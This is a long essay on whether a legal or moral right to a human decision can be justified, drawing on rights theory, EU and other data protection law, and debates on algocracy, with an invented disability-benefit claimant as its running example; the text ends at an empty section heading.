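# Can a right to a human decision be justified as a defence of human agency against technocratic systems?

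## What is a right to a human decision, and what would it take to justify one?

A right to a human decision is a claim that a person, and not only an automated system, should make or review certain decisions. Most of the disputed decisions are made by institutions about individuals, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan, release a defendant on bail or send an offender to prison. Institutions have begun to hand these decisions to software that classifies people based on past cases, and philosophers, lawyers and governments have proposed such a right in response. Defenders say that it protects human agency, the capacity to form purposes, act on them and answer for what one does. Critics doubt that it protects anything a better machine would not protect equally well. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Huq complained that no jurisdiction had said precisely what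 the right contains, given a clear reason for it or defined where it applies.

### Three forms of the right

In an invented case, Denise is a former school cook with multiple sclerosis. Some days she can walk to the shops, but on others she cannot hold a pan. She claims disability benefit through an online form. A machine-learning system, which applies patterns found in past cases to new ones, compares her answers and medical records with several hundred thousand earlier claims and scores her just under the threshold for payment. A refusal letter goes out the same afternoon, though no official has read her file. This is a machine decision, meaning one that an automated system reaches without human judgment on the particular case.

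*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three proposals that are often called a right to a human decision.

Under a right to contest, Denise could take the refusal to a person with the power to change it. The machine still decides first. She has to ask for the review and wait without money until it ends, and claimants whom the machine approves never deal with anyone. What the right gives her also depends heavily on whether the reviewer reads the file afresh and asks about her bad days, or only checks that the software ran without a fault. Huq points out that the phrase "meaningful review" could mean either.

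A right to opt out applies from the moment a claim is filed. Denise could ask for an official to decide hers instead of the machine, while her neighbour, who wants an answer by Friday, leaves his with the machine. The option is less useful than it seems if she first learns of the machine's role when her claim is refused, or if she would have to wait eight months for an official.

A reserved domain removes the choice between a human and a machine decision. If the legislature bars machines from deciding disability claims, an official decides every claim, even that of a man who would much rather have the machine because the last official he met called him a scrounger.

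Defenders of the right mean different things by it. John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law at Oxford, said in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that it is primarily a right to have a human make the decision in the first place, not a right to appeal. He then linked it to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's thesis that there are some decisions computers should never be allowed to make. These claims differ because letting people opt out of automated decisions would satisfy the first, while the second requires reserving some decisions for humans.

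### The moment at which a person must judge

The benefits office might reply that people already contributed to Denise's refusal, since engineers built the system and officials made the past decisions it learned from. Huq accepts the factual part of this reply. Designers choose the type of algorithm and, if it is a neural network (layers of simple connected units that transform an input step by step), the number of layers and how they connect. People also select, label and clean the data, and their habits carry over into the results. If past officials were hard on claimants with fluctuating conditions, the system's decisions will probably be harsh too. People then maintain the running system. A right that required only some human contribution, at some point, would therefore require nothing new, because every system already has that.

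Huq concludes that the right must require human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has encountered a person in actual use and classified her. The engineers who set the threshold did not know that Denise existed, so whatever judgment they exercised was not about her. Huq compares the demand to the legal distinction between rules and standards. Legislators fix the content of a rule in advance ("no benefit for anyone who can walk 200 metres"), whereas someone has to give a standard its content afterwards, with the case in view ("no benefit for anyone reasonably able to work"). A right to a human decision, like a standard, requires someone to do some of the thinking afterwards.

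Huq's wording of the requirement best fits the right to contest. Under an opt-out or a reserved domain, the machine never classifies Denise, and Huq allows for this by adding that a person may also replace the machine entirely. All three forms require a person to judge the particular case once it arises. Huq also wrote in 2020 that no machine yet ran without human designers, but that this might change. The argument about timing does not depend on that premise, because Denise could still ask that a person look at her claim even if machines came to design other machines.

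A separate difficulty is deciding how much an official must contribute before a decision counts as human, especially when the official works from the machine's recommendation. Even with a clear line, defenders of the right must explain why it matters that the human judgment comes late instead of early. Huq warns that without such an explanation, the right amounts to something like "an aesthetic preference".

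### Technocratic systems and three bearers of agency

One explanation is that late human judgment protects agency against technocratic systems. A technocratic system is an institution that settles public questions by expert or technical methods and leaves the people affected little room to take part or object. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas 2022) describes technocratic decision-making as turning political judgments into questions of technical expertise. On this account, corporate, bureaucratic and political elites choose the values that go into AI systems, often with little democratic control. How ill someone must be to receive public support is a political question, and no data set will resolve citizens' disagreements about it. In Denise's case, the answer has become a number, which a contractor may have chosen to keep spending within a forecast.

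By this definition, however, a system can be technocratic without machines. An office would be just as technocratic if a medical panel drew up a points table in private and clerks applied it strictly. Conversely, a legislature could hold open hearings on the threshold, publish it, let claimants challenge it and only then have a machine apply it. Defenders of a right to a human decision therefore have to explain why an objection to technocracy supports having humans decide.

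"Human agency" needs similar care, because three parties in Denise's case have it. Denise has purposes of her own and can explain herself to someone who is deciding about her. The official who might decide her claim has a different kind of agency, the ability to weigh a case and answer for the result. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes this distinction in discussing why the law requires reasons. Giving reasons respects the autonomy of the person who receives the decision, but it also respects the decision-maker, who as an autonomous person needs reasons for acting. The third party is the political community, whose members decide together what they owe to the sick. Tasioulas values their participation in such decisions partly because it affirms their status as free and equal citizens.

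An argument about one of these bearers may not apply to the others. An official with wide discretion exercises plenty of agency and may use it to be high-handed with Denise. Citizens might vote, after a fair debate, to automate disability claims, and a court that struck down the law to protect Denise's agency would be overriding theirs. A domain reserved for human decisions might keep officials in practice at judging but take a choice away from a claimant who wanted the machine. Anyone who says that machines threaten human agency has to say whose agency they mean and show that the proposed right benefits those people.

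### From an interest to a right

Even if someone shows that Denise would be better off with a human decision, she may still have no right to one. According to Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, a person has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of that person's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to be under a duty. Philosophers call this the interest theory of rights. Raz holds that a duty replaces some of the other reasons for and against an action, rather than simply being weighed alongside them. If the office owes Denise a human decision, it may not refuse her one merely because the machine would be a little cheaper this year.

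Tasioulas, in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015), turns the theory into an argument with steps. Tasioulas has human rights in view, the moral rights that all people have simply because they are human. Applied to human decisions, the argument would run:

1. Having a person decide serves one or more basic interests of every human being in the society in question.
2. In each person's case, that interest is important enough to justify placing others under a duty.
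3. The duty is feasible, given what people and societies of that time are like.
4. Everyone in that society therefore has a right to a human decision.

The second step is difficult because something can be important in the everyday sense without anyone having a duty to provide it. Few things matter more to a good life than romantic love, as Tasioulas observes, but nobody has a duty to provide it, and love given out of duty would not be what the other person wanted. A human decision might be a little like this. If Denise wants an official's real attention, a duty to assign an official to her case may not secure it, since the official may be bored.

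The third step is to consider the burdens of the right. Tasioulas asks whether others could meet the duty for everybody at once, and whether doing so would sacrifice too much of other values, including other rights. A human right to the highest attainable standard of health care probably fails this test. For a right to a human decision, the burden depends heavily on whether officials must decide every claim or only review contested refusals. Suppose Denise's office receives 400,000 claims a year, a careful decision takes an official two hours, and an official works 1,600 hours a year. Deciding every claim by hand would take 800,000 hours, or 500 officials. If a machine decided first and refused half the claims, and one in five refused claimants contested the result, officials would have 40,000 files to review, which would take 80,000 hours, or 50 officials. These figures are invented, but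 a gap of roughly this size is easy to imagine, and the salaries of the other 450 officials might have to come out of the benefit itself.

On Raz's account, competing considerations may defeat one of the duties that an interest would otherwise support but not another, so the same interest could give Denise a right to contest and no right to opt out. Rights also produce new duties as circumstances change, so it is no objection that nobody claimed such a right a century ago. Raz's example is the right to political participation, which came to require governments to publish their plans and reasons once states had developed large bureaucracies.

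### Good policies, strict duties and reserved domains

Many good reasons for keeping officials involved in claims do not establish a right to a human decision. Tasioulas notes that judges may have a duty to show mercy even though a properly convicted criminal has no right to it. The criminal's interest in leniency is not enough to create the duty, which must also rest on other goods, such as the benefit to society of sparing those who have already repented. Reasons for human decisions can also depend on goods beyond the claimant's own interest. Suppose the office wants officials to read files because they catch faults in the software. Reading a random twentieth of the files might catch most of those faults. If Denise's file is not in the sample, the policy has worked as intended, though no official has read her file. She may think the sample is too small, but without a right to a human decision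 she cannot say that the office has wronged her in particular.

Tasioulas and Raz disagree about how far public benefits can help justify an individual's right. For Tasioulas, the positive case for a right rests only on the interests of the person who holds it. Raz allows public benefits to add weight to those interests. He argues that journalists have a right to protect their sources because their interest in gathering information serves the public, and English common law mostly defends free speech in a similar way. On Raz's view, the public benefit of officials catching faults could therefore add weight to Denise's own interest in a human decision, while Tasioulas would count it as support for a policy. Raz's version makes the right easier to establish but also more fragile, since the right would weaken if the office found another way to catch the faults.

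A reserved domain raises a further problem, because no claimant can waive it. The will theory, a rival to the interest theory, holds that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. Wenar's encyclopedia entry on rights quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's phrase for such a holder, "a small scale sovereign". A claimant who prefers the machine lacks this control, since he cannot release the office from its duty. For a will theorist, then, a reserved domain is not his right at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a continuing debate over whether unwaivable rights are possible. The interest theory accommodates such a right more easily. Raz holds that a right to education grounds a duty to provide each person with educational opportunities whether or not that person wants them, and that someone can have a right that runs against his interests overall.

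Even so, the interest theorist must show that each claimant has an interest strong enough to bind the office against the claimant's own wishes. People who want reserved domains often appeal instead to the kind of society in which human beings answer to one another for grave decisions. In *Right‐Based Moralities*, the next chapter of the same book, Raz argues that some fundamental moral duties do not derive from rights. Everyone has an interest in living in a tolerant and cultured society, but Raz reports the common view that my interest in such a society is not enough to put anyone under a duty to create one. A society that reserves certain judgments for humans could well be a good of this sort.

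One could instead assign the right to the political community. *Group rights and shared interests* argues that individual interests alone cannot justify a genuine group right, so anyone defending one must first attribute to the group an interest of its own that cannot be reduced to its members' interests. It is simpler to say that the state has a duty to keep machines from making some decisions, and that no individual holds a matching right. This duty could be just as strict as one owed to individuals, but it would change who may complain of a breach and whether the consent of the person affected makes any difference.

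### Results and procedures

Reasons for a human decision also differ in whether better machines could weaken them. An instrumental reason is based on a procedure's results. Denise might want an official because an official would notice that her condition varies from day to day, which the form has no box for. A non-instrumental reason doesn't depend on results, so it would still apply if the official and the machine were certain to reach the same answer.

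Tasioulas illustrates the difference with two uses of AI. In diagnosing cancer, accuracy may be all that matters, and a patient has little reason to care whether a doctor or a program made the diagnosis. In criminal sentencing, using a robot judge seems to sacrifice the reciprocity among citizens that Tasioulas regards as central to the rule of law, even if the robot's sentences are less biased than a human judge's. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) puts the non-instrumental claim more strongly. Where fundamental interests such as life and liberty are at stake, a machine's decision can itself be an injustice even when human experts agree that it is right.

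Instrumental reasons are easier to test than non-instrumental ones, and so easier to refute. A defender who relies on accuracy must concede once the machine is more accurate, and may end up accepting Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Non-instrumental reasons do not depend on the error rate, but someone who relies on them has to say what a correct machine decision lacks, and how many wrong decisions it would be worth accepting to keep it. If officials wrongly refuse three claimants in a hundred and the machine wrongly refuses one, keeping the officials means wrongly refusing two more people in every hundred, who have rent to pay.

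On the interest theory, even if a machine's refusal insults Denise, the insult can ground a right to a human decision only if it sets back some interest of hers. Raz argues that if respect for persons required a human decision whether or not she had any interest in one, that requirement would at best be a duty with no corresponding right. Tasioulas says something similar about purely symbolic wrongs. Neo-Nazis who desecrate a Jewish cemetery deny the equal dignity of the people buried there, but arguably violate no human right, because it is hard to see how the dead have interests that anyone could harm. Raz thinks that people do have an interest in being respected as persons, which could ground such a right. Someone still has to show that a machine decision harms that interest, and harms it enough to justify the cost of an official.

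### What a justification has to answer

Each proposed justification therefore has to answer some plain questions.

- Whose agency or interest does the human decision protect, and does that party gain anything when a person judges the particular case?
- Is the interest strong enough to put an institution under a duty, once the cost to other people counts as well?
- Does it support a review, an opt-out or a reserved domain, and may the person affected waive it?
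- Would the reason survive if the machine made fewer mistakes than the official?
- Could something other than a human decision protect the same interest as well, or better?

Even those who care most about agency disagree on the last question. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers motives for the right that range from accuracy to individual dignity and concludes that it has failed on all of them. Adam-Prassl would instead have the law foster human agency by involving people before, after and above "the loop", the running process in which the system decides. In Denise's case this might mean a public say over the threshold before the system starts, a way to challenge its refusals, and a regulator with the power to switch it off. A way to challenge refusals looks very much like a right to contest, so one can reject a general right to a human decision and still keep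 one of its forms.

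## Where does the law recognise such a right, and what reasons has it given?

European law has contained something like a right to a human decision since 1978. Legislators have since tried all three forms of it, generally moving from the strictest towards the mildest.

### A French ban and a European opt-out

Article 2 of France's 1978 law on data processing and civil liberties barred judges from resting any decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct", in Huq's translation, on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. A judge who based a sentence on a computer's personality profile would have broken this rule even after thinking hard about the case. A second clause let officials and companies consult such a profile as long as they did not rely on it alone. Article 2 had no exceptions, and the person on trial could not waive it. But it covered only appraisals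 of conduct, and a program that worked out how far Denise can walk probably would not have counted as one.

In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive required every member state to legislate for a version of the right. Article 15 covered decisions that significantly affected a person and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate something about her, such as her creditworthiness or her work. The international lawyer Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, describes it as an individual right to opt out. The right had two exceptions. A state could permit automated decisions through a statute that protected the person's legitimate interests. Companies could also use them for contracts if they granted the person's request or gave her some way to put her side, so a bank needed a safeguard only when its software refused a loan.

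Member states implemented Article 15 in different ways. An Italian statute barred courts from relying solely on automated processing but let people object when a private company did so, combining a reserved domain with an opt-out. These laws had little effect. Lee Bygrave, a data protection scholar, called Article 15 a "house of cards". Huq found a single German decision that touched on the right, and the court held that the right did not cover credit scoring.

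The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, binds companies and most public bodies directly and carries fines in the millions of euros. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. When an exception removes the right to avoid an automated decision, the person therefore usually still has a right to contest it.

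Article 22 would protect Denise less than it would protect a borrower, even though the decision on her claim determines whether she has an income while she is sick. A benefits office normally acts under a statute, and where a statute authorises machine decisions, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the claimant. The legislature chooses those measures. Her claim depends on medical records, and the GDPR has a stricter rule for health data, but a legislature can satisfy that rule too by showing a substantial public interest and adding safeguards.

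The word "solely" creates another way to avoid Article 22. According to official guidance that Huq cites, the article does not apply if a person meaningfully reviews the machine's result before it takes effect, and the GDPR does not specify how good the review must be. Experiments can test whether such reviewers really decide anything.

### Scores that other people act on

The EU Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A bank had refused someone a loan after seeing a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency only outlined its method, treating the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because it was the bank that refused the loan.

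A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court whether the score was itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted before the ruling in GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR’s ‘Automated Decision-Making’ Rules*). The Court held that it was. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from either institution, because the bank did not know how the score was produced and the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided an exception.

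The ruling considerably widened what counts as a machine decision. If a contractor scored Denise's claim and the office nearly always followed the score, the contractor could not easily escape Article 22 by pointing to the official who signed the letter. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Unlike an opt-out, it therefore protects claimants who have never heard of the GDPR or would not take the trouble to object. A person can still lift the prohibition by consenting, so it does not create a reserved domain.

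### Wider reach, weaker form

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The new text would no longer mention a right, and would allow significant decisions to rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The new phrasing alone would permit the same decisions as the old, because "not unless" and "only where" are logically equivalent. But Article 22 would then read as a condition on how an organisation works rather than as something the organisation owes to Denise, and a duty to meet such a condition need not correspond to anyone's right.

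The change to the contract exception would matter more in practice. A bank that employs loan officers has trouble showing that a machine decision is "necessary" for a loan. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the proposal would allow a machine decision to count as necessary even where a person could have made it.

National governments resisted the new phrasing but accepted the looser exception. In an explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency of the Council of the EU kept the existing structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the Council's draft negotiating text from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has a recital, or explanatory passage, under which a company may automate a contractual decision even if a human could also take it. Where several automated methods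 would work equally well, the company should pick the less intrusive one, but it would not have to compare them with a decision by a person.

EU governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament has its own position. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 remains as legislators wrote it in 2016.

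Britain kept a copy of Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles. The general restriction now applies only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A refused borrower in Leeds would have only these safeguards, while Denise, because of her medical records, would keep something closer to the older protection.

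The right has been spreading outside Europe. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows people to demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect their interests and to reject those made by a machine alone. Virginia's consumer data law, also from 2021, lets residents opt out of profiling used in decisions about loans, housing and insurance, among other things, but it does not bind state agencies. California's privacy regulator completed more detailed rules in September 2025, which impose duties on businesses from January 2027. Consumers may opt out of automated systems that replace human judgment in significant decisions, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result.

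More people in more countries can claim some version of the right now than in 1995, and since the SCHUFA ruling it has covered more systems. But often they can only ask a person to review a decision that a machine has already made. California's regulator treats the chance to appeal to a person as an adequate substitute for opting out of automated decisions, and British law has made the same substitution for most decisions.

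### The reasons lawmakers gave

Huq finds little evidence of what motivated the drafters of the 1995 directive. According to Bygrave, they feared that automation would "diminish the role played by persons in shaping important decision-making processes". Huq replies that this is a tautology, since people make fewer of the decisions if machines make more of them, and that it doesn't explain why this is bad.

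This criticism fits Bygrave's sentence but is a little unfair to the drafters, who did give a reason. The "persons" could be the officials whom software displaces or the people whom those officials judge, and the European Commission discussed the second group in its memorandum on its 1990 draft. It argued that individuals have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose their influence when a powerful institution judges them only by their "data shadow". This reason concerns the agency of the person affected. In 1992 the Commission added the worry that officials might give too much weight to a result that looked objective and so abdicate their own responsibility.

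Neither reason fits Article 15 well. If Denise needs a chance to influence the outcome, a machine that took in her statement and revised its answer might give her one. An official who approves whatever the computer proposes has abdicated responsibility in just the way the Commission feared, but a rule against solely automated decisions may not apply, because the official formally took the decision.

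Shany found a longer list of reasons in the preambles, explanatory reports and drafting records of later laws. Lawmakers worried about arbitrary power, weak accountability and democratic legitimacy, discrimination, exclusion from the process, and decisions without empathy that offend human dignity. Several of these concerns would support a remedy other than a human decision. To find out whether a system discriminates, for example, someone has to compare its results across thousands of claims, which an official who reads only Denise's file cannot do. Dignity bears more directly on who decides, but it is hard to reconcile with the exceptions, because if it is degrading for a machine to refuse someone a loan, it is still degrading when the machine was necessary for the contract.

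The case for loosening the right has rested mostly on cost and legal certainty. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to cut compliance costs, improve competitiveness and make the law clearer for firms, while preserving existing protections. It carried out no impact assessment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, reports that many national delegations complained about this, though chiefly in connection with other parts of the package. The Commission has thus argued that human decisions are expensive without estimating what people would lose without them.

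### Juries, hearings and a sentencing score

American law has no general counterpart to Article 22, but Huq finds hints of one in criminal procedure, which the GDPR does not cover. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives people accused of crimes the right to a jury. Huq argues that if a judge may not take the jury's place, a machine surely may not. The inference is plausible as law, but it supports a right to a human decision less than it seems, because judges are human too. A right that excludes even judges must protect something like judgment by fellow citizens or a check on officials, and having a human decide does not guarantee either.

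Due process may also imply a right to a human decision. American courts take it to require notice and some kind of hearing before the state deprives a person of something important, and Huq suggests that a hearing may make little sense without a human to hear or read the arguments. As of 2020, no court had faced a direct challenge on either ground, perhaps because officials used the tools to support their decisions and did not formally hand the decisions over to them.

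The nearest case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin defendant objected to a court's use of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, in sentencing him. He had limited ability to examine how the program worked, and it relied on data about groups. An expert witness for the defence pointed out that the judge did not know whether the program was comparing him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that he could dispute or explain what went into the score because the program had used public records and his own answers. But the court added that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

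That limit binds the judge whatever the defendant prefers, so it works like a small reserved domain. The court reasoned that such scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. The same objection would apply to a judge who looked up reoffending rates in a printed table, so if the objection is sound, it counts against reasoning from group statistics by people as well as by machines.

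### A new human right?

Shany argued in December 2023 that the right to a human decision is "well on its way" to becoming a human right in international law. It would be a new one, because it is hard to derive from established rights such as privacy, free expression or due process. Under international law every human being holds human rights, nobody can lose them through status or conduct, and states owe duties to respect them and to protect people from violations by others, including companies. On Shany's account, a candidate right tends to gain acceptance when its supporters can offer three things:

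- moral claims that explain why everyone should have the right and why states should bear the duties;
- an analysis of the problem on which the benefits of recognising the right outweigh the costs;
- broad political support across countries.

Shany thinks the moral case for the right is strong, since the reasons lawmakers give for it resemble those behind rights to due process, political participation and equality. Lawmakers describe the problem as a fast-moving technology with uncertain effects, and they worry especially about facial recognition by the police and prediction in the courts. The case is weaker on political support, which Shany concedes lawmakers seldom claim, though he expects this to change as the right spreads. By the end of 2023, an updated Council of Europe data protection treaty had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed to take effect. An African Union convention with a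 version of the right had taken effect that June.

These states may not all support the same thing. Shany acknowledges that their laws differ over which decisions they cover, how much a human must do, and whether the right is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. The Council of Europe treaty protects a person from solely automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". On its face, this is a right to have one's views considered, and a state could accept it while doubting that a human must make the final decision.

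Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, observes that people may have good reason to insist on an AI system where it performs better than humans, and may frame that demand as a right. A patient could appeal to the right to the highest attainable standard of health. Someone waiting for public benefits could argue that prompt access requires automation. Denise's neighbour, who wants his answer by Friday, would then have his own human rights argument, which a domain reserved for human decisions would override.

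In the 2025 paper, Shany is also more cautious about what international institutions will do. By then they had made few if any effective changes to human rights law in response to AI, and many people in the field fear "rights inflation", a multiplication of new rights. States also wrote that law mainly to restrain governments, but private companies build and run many of the systems in question. Shany therefore recommends starting with informal standards, built around seven principles, before attempting a treaty.

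### From a legal right to a moral one

Shany's test describes how rights gain recognition, and a claim could pass it because of popular but mistaken arguments. The number of laws adds less support than one might expect, because the legislatures did not reach their conclusions independently. The 1995 directive adapted the French rule and the GDPR replaced the directive, so much of the European agreement derives from the French rule. A legislature may also borrow a clause for reasons that have little to do with the people the clause protects. Huq suggests that large technology firms might accept some right to a human decision if the alternative were conflicting national rules.

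Legal experience is more useful for judging whether institutions could bear the duty, which was the third step in Tasioulas's argument. European banks and welfare offices have been subject to versions of the right for three decades and have kept operating. But this is weak evidence that they could honour it for everyone, since hardly anybody enforced it for most of that time.

Neither enacting nor repealing a right to a human decision proves whether it is morally justified. If the Parliament agrees to loosen Article 22 because the change saves businesses money, any moral claim a borrower had against a machine decision will be just as strong afterwards. The statutes do give a starting point for arguing about what form the right should take. When legislators in Britain and California cut back the right to avoid a machine decision, they kept a way to reach a person once the decision was made.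 They may have kept it only because it is cheap. Even so, anyone who wants an opt-out or a reserved domain has to explain why a good review afterwards would not be enough, and the drafters offered little to support such an explanation.

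## Would keeping decisions in human hands protect people against technocratic systems?

The benefits office exercises public power over Denise. Many political philosophers think an institution must not only use such power well but also have legitimacy, the moral right to rule. A foreign army that seized the office would have no right to run it, even if it ran it flawlessly. Technocratic systems raise a milder form of this worry because they may decide well but give the people affected no part in the decision. Some defenders of human decisions think officials make public power more legitimate, while others claim, more cautiously, that officials make it harder to abuse.

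### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher states the legitimacy argument precisely. An algocracy is a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information used to make decisions, and so shape what people can do within the system. Officials may still work there. Danaher worries about opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the reasoning behind its decisions, which can happen even if nobody has misused their data.

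The argument adapts the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Suppose that some political decisions really are better than others, and that a small group is unusually good at finding them. It seems to follow that this group should rule. Estlund replies that rulers owe everyone else a justification in terms they can understand, and superior knowledge does not supply one. People who want algorithms in government because they are quick and accurate face the same reply, Danaher thinks, since they favour a machine for the reason that others favoured an elite. The argument runs:

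1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces people's scope to do either.
3. Growing reliance on such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks a loss of participation threatens legitimacy but doesn't necessarily destroy it, because results contribute to legitimacy too. If only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. But the procedure can't be all that counts either, because a respectful process could then be legitimate however disastrous its decisions. Large enough gains in accuracy or fairness could therefore outweigh a loss of participation.

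Danaher says that people must understand more than a system's general purpose, because citizens who are moral equals must be able to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions. Denise would need to know more than that the software identifies people who are too ill to work. If she knew that it gives weight to hospital admissions, for example, she could object that doctors mostly treat her condition without admitting her.

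Several things can keep people from understanding how these systems work. Companies protect their software as a trade secret, and governments keep theirs secret so that people cannot game it. Machine-learning systems generate their own rules, which even their programmers may struggle to explain. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so nobody may understand how the whole collection works. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is room. The workers know that this saves space, but they could not find a particular book without the software.

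*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a 2025 reply to Danaher, argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of rulers' duties, rather than because of the opacity itself. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so one cannot simply apply to it the standards that philosophers developed for human rulers. This is a fair point about the software, but the ministry that installed it does have duties, and contracting with a supplier does not remove them. Denise's complaint is then against the ministry, which might answer it by publishing how the system works, without requiring an official to decide anything.

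### Whether officials would restore what people lost

Even if Danaher is right about algocracy, a right to a human decision does not follow without two more steps:

4. When a person makes or reviews a decision, the people subject to it regain the ability to take part in it and understand it.
5. Keeping decisions in human hands therefore protects the legitimacy of public power.

Danaher doubts that human review would work on its own. If nobody can understand the algorithm, the reviewer can't either. If specialists can understand it, Denise and any court that hears her case must rely on what the specialists tell them, which would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts. Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts for almost everything, but he regards this as a compromise that we should improve on if we can, and fears that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and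 everyone else.

The older criticism of technocracy gives reasons to doubt that removing the algorithm and letting officials decide from the start would help either. Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic account of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, thought that bureaucracy works better the more completely it excludes love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation. He also described an ideal of the modern judge as a vending machine that takes in the papers and the fee and gives out a judgment, with reasons read off from the legal code. If Denise's official had to apply a points table like the one imagined earlier, she could talk for an hour about her bad days and gain no points.

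Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who criticised technocracy in the 1960s, located the harm earlier in the process. He argued that once government treats political questions as technical ones, citizens have nothing left to discuss, and that the remedy is public debate. In Denise's case, the ministry settled the political question when it set the threshold, perhaps years before she applied. An official who applies that threshold to her file does not reopen the question, so the late human judgment that Huq identified as the core of the right does not provide this remedy.

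Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, describes public administration as a technology made up of rules, institutions, spaces and people. Welfare offices monitored, excluded and informally punished people long before they had computers. Langford therefore warns against romanticising a "human/e state" that automation has supposedly destroyed. Automation is also not always hard to follow. By 1972, Norway's housing benefit calculations were fully automated. A citizen can check a program that applies published rules one by one more easily than an official's impression of who seems deserving. Whether people can understand a decision therefore depends more on the rule behind it than on who applies the rule.

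Step 4 is more plausible when officials have discretion, because they can then respond to something that whoever wrote the rule overlooked. Discretion may also matter to the political community, which is a separate question from whether it protects Denise's own agency. Huq points out that discretion lets the law develop over time and stops lawmakers from settling everything in advance. Huq adds that a liberal democracy has reason to want a place where people can second-guess authority, but sees no reason why that place must be where officials decide individual cases. For example, Parliament could review the threshold every year.

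### An accountable automated state

Discretion also weakens democratic control, since voters did not choose the official and cannot easily find out how she uses it. Coglianese (2021) defends automation on this ground in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*. American administrative law, which governs public agencies, exists largely to keep officials faithful to what the legislature asked of them. Officials may shirk, follow their own views or serve an industry that has won them over. Software is not subject to bribery or boredom, and if its designers answer to the public, it may carry out the legislature's wishes more faithfully than people do.

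Disability benefits are one of Coglianese's examples. A 2011 study looked at the fifteen most active judges in one US Social Security Administration office that hears appeals from refused claimants. Some granted fewer than 10 percent of claims and others more than 90 percent. The files may have differed somewhat, but a gap that wide suggests that a claimant's income depended greatly on which judge heard the case, an arrangement no legislature had voted for. People who defend human decisions on democratic grounds have to explain why letting each judge apply a different threshold serves democracy better than setting a single one that citizens can at least argue about.

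Coglianese also argues that automation could make legislatures clearer about their aims. An algorithm needs an objective that someone can state mathematically, so legislators who call for automated decisions in a statute may have to state its purpose more exactly. Coglianese thinks that agencies could justify opaque algorithms by disclosing their objective and design and testing their results against the existing process. Similarly, an agency that fines a food company for storing perishable food too warm has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works.

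The thermometer comparison works only for some public decisions. Everyone agrees on what a temperature is, so anyone can test a thermometer against a better one. But citizens disagree about who is too ill to work, and testing the machine against past officials would only show that it reproduces their decisions, including any harshness towards fluctuating conditions. The legislature might respond by writing a more exact statute, but it might also leave the statute vague and let a contractor choose the machine's objective. Coglianese's defence depends on designers being accountable to the public, and in Denise's case nobody has met that condition.

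Meeting it would require public control over the objective, the threshold and the tests, but not a human decision on each claim. Coglianese opposes a right to a human decision because such a right would preserve all the flaws of human judgment for the sake of one virtue, empathy, which many human decisions lack anyway. Coglianese would have courts consider a right to human empathy instead. A machine might decide Denise's claim while an official, freed from paperwork, listens to her and helps her through the process. By one estimate that Coglianese cites, US federal employees spend only 2 percent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, so there is room for more. But if the official cannot change anything, being listened to gives Denise no more power over the office than she had before.

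### Officials as a brake on power

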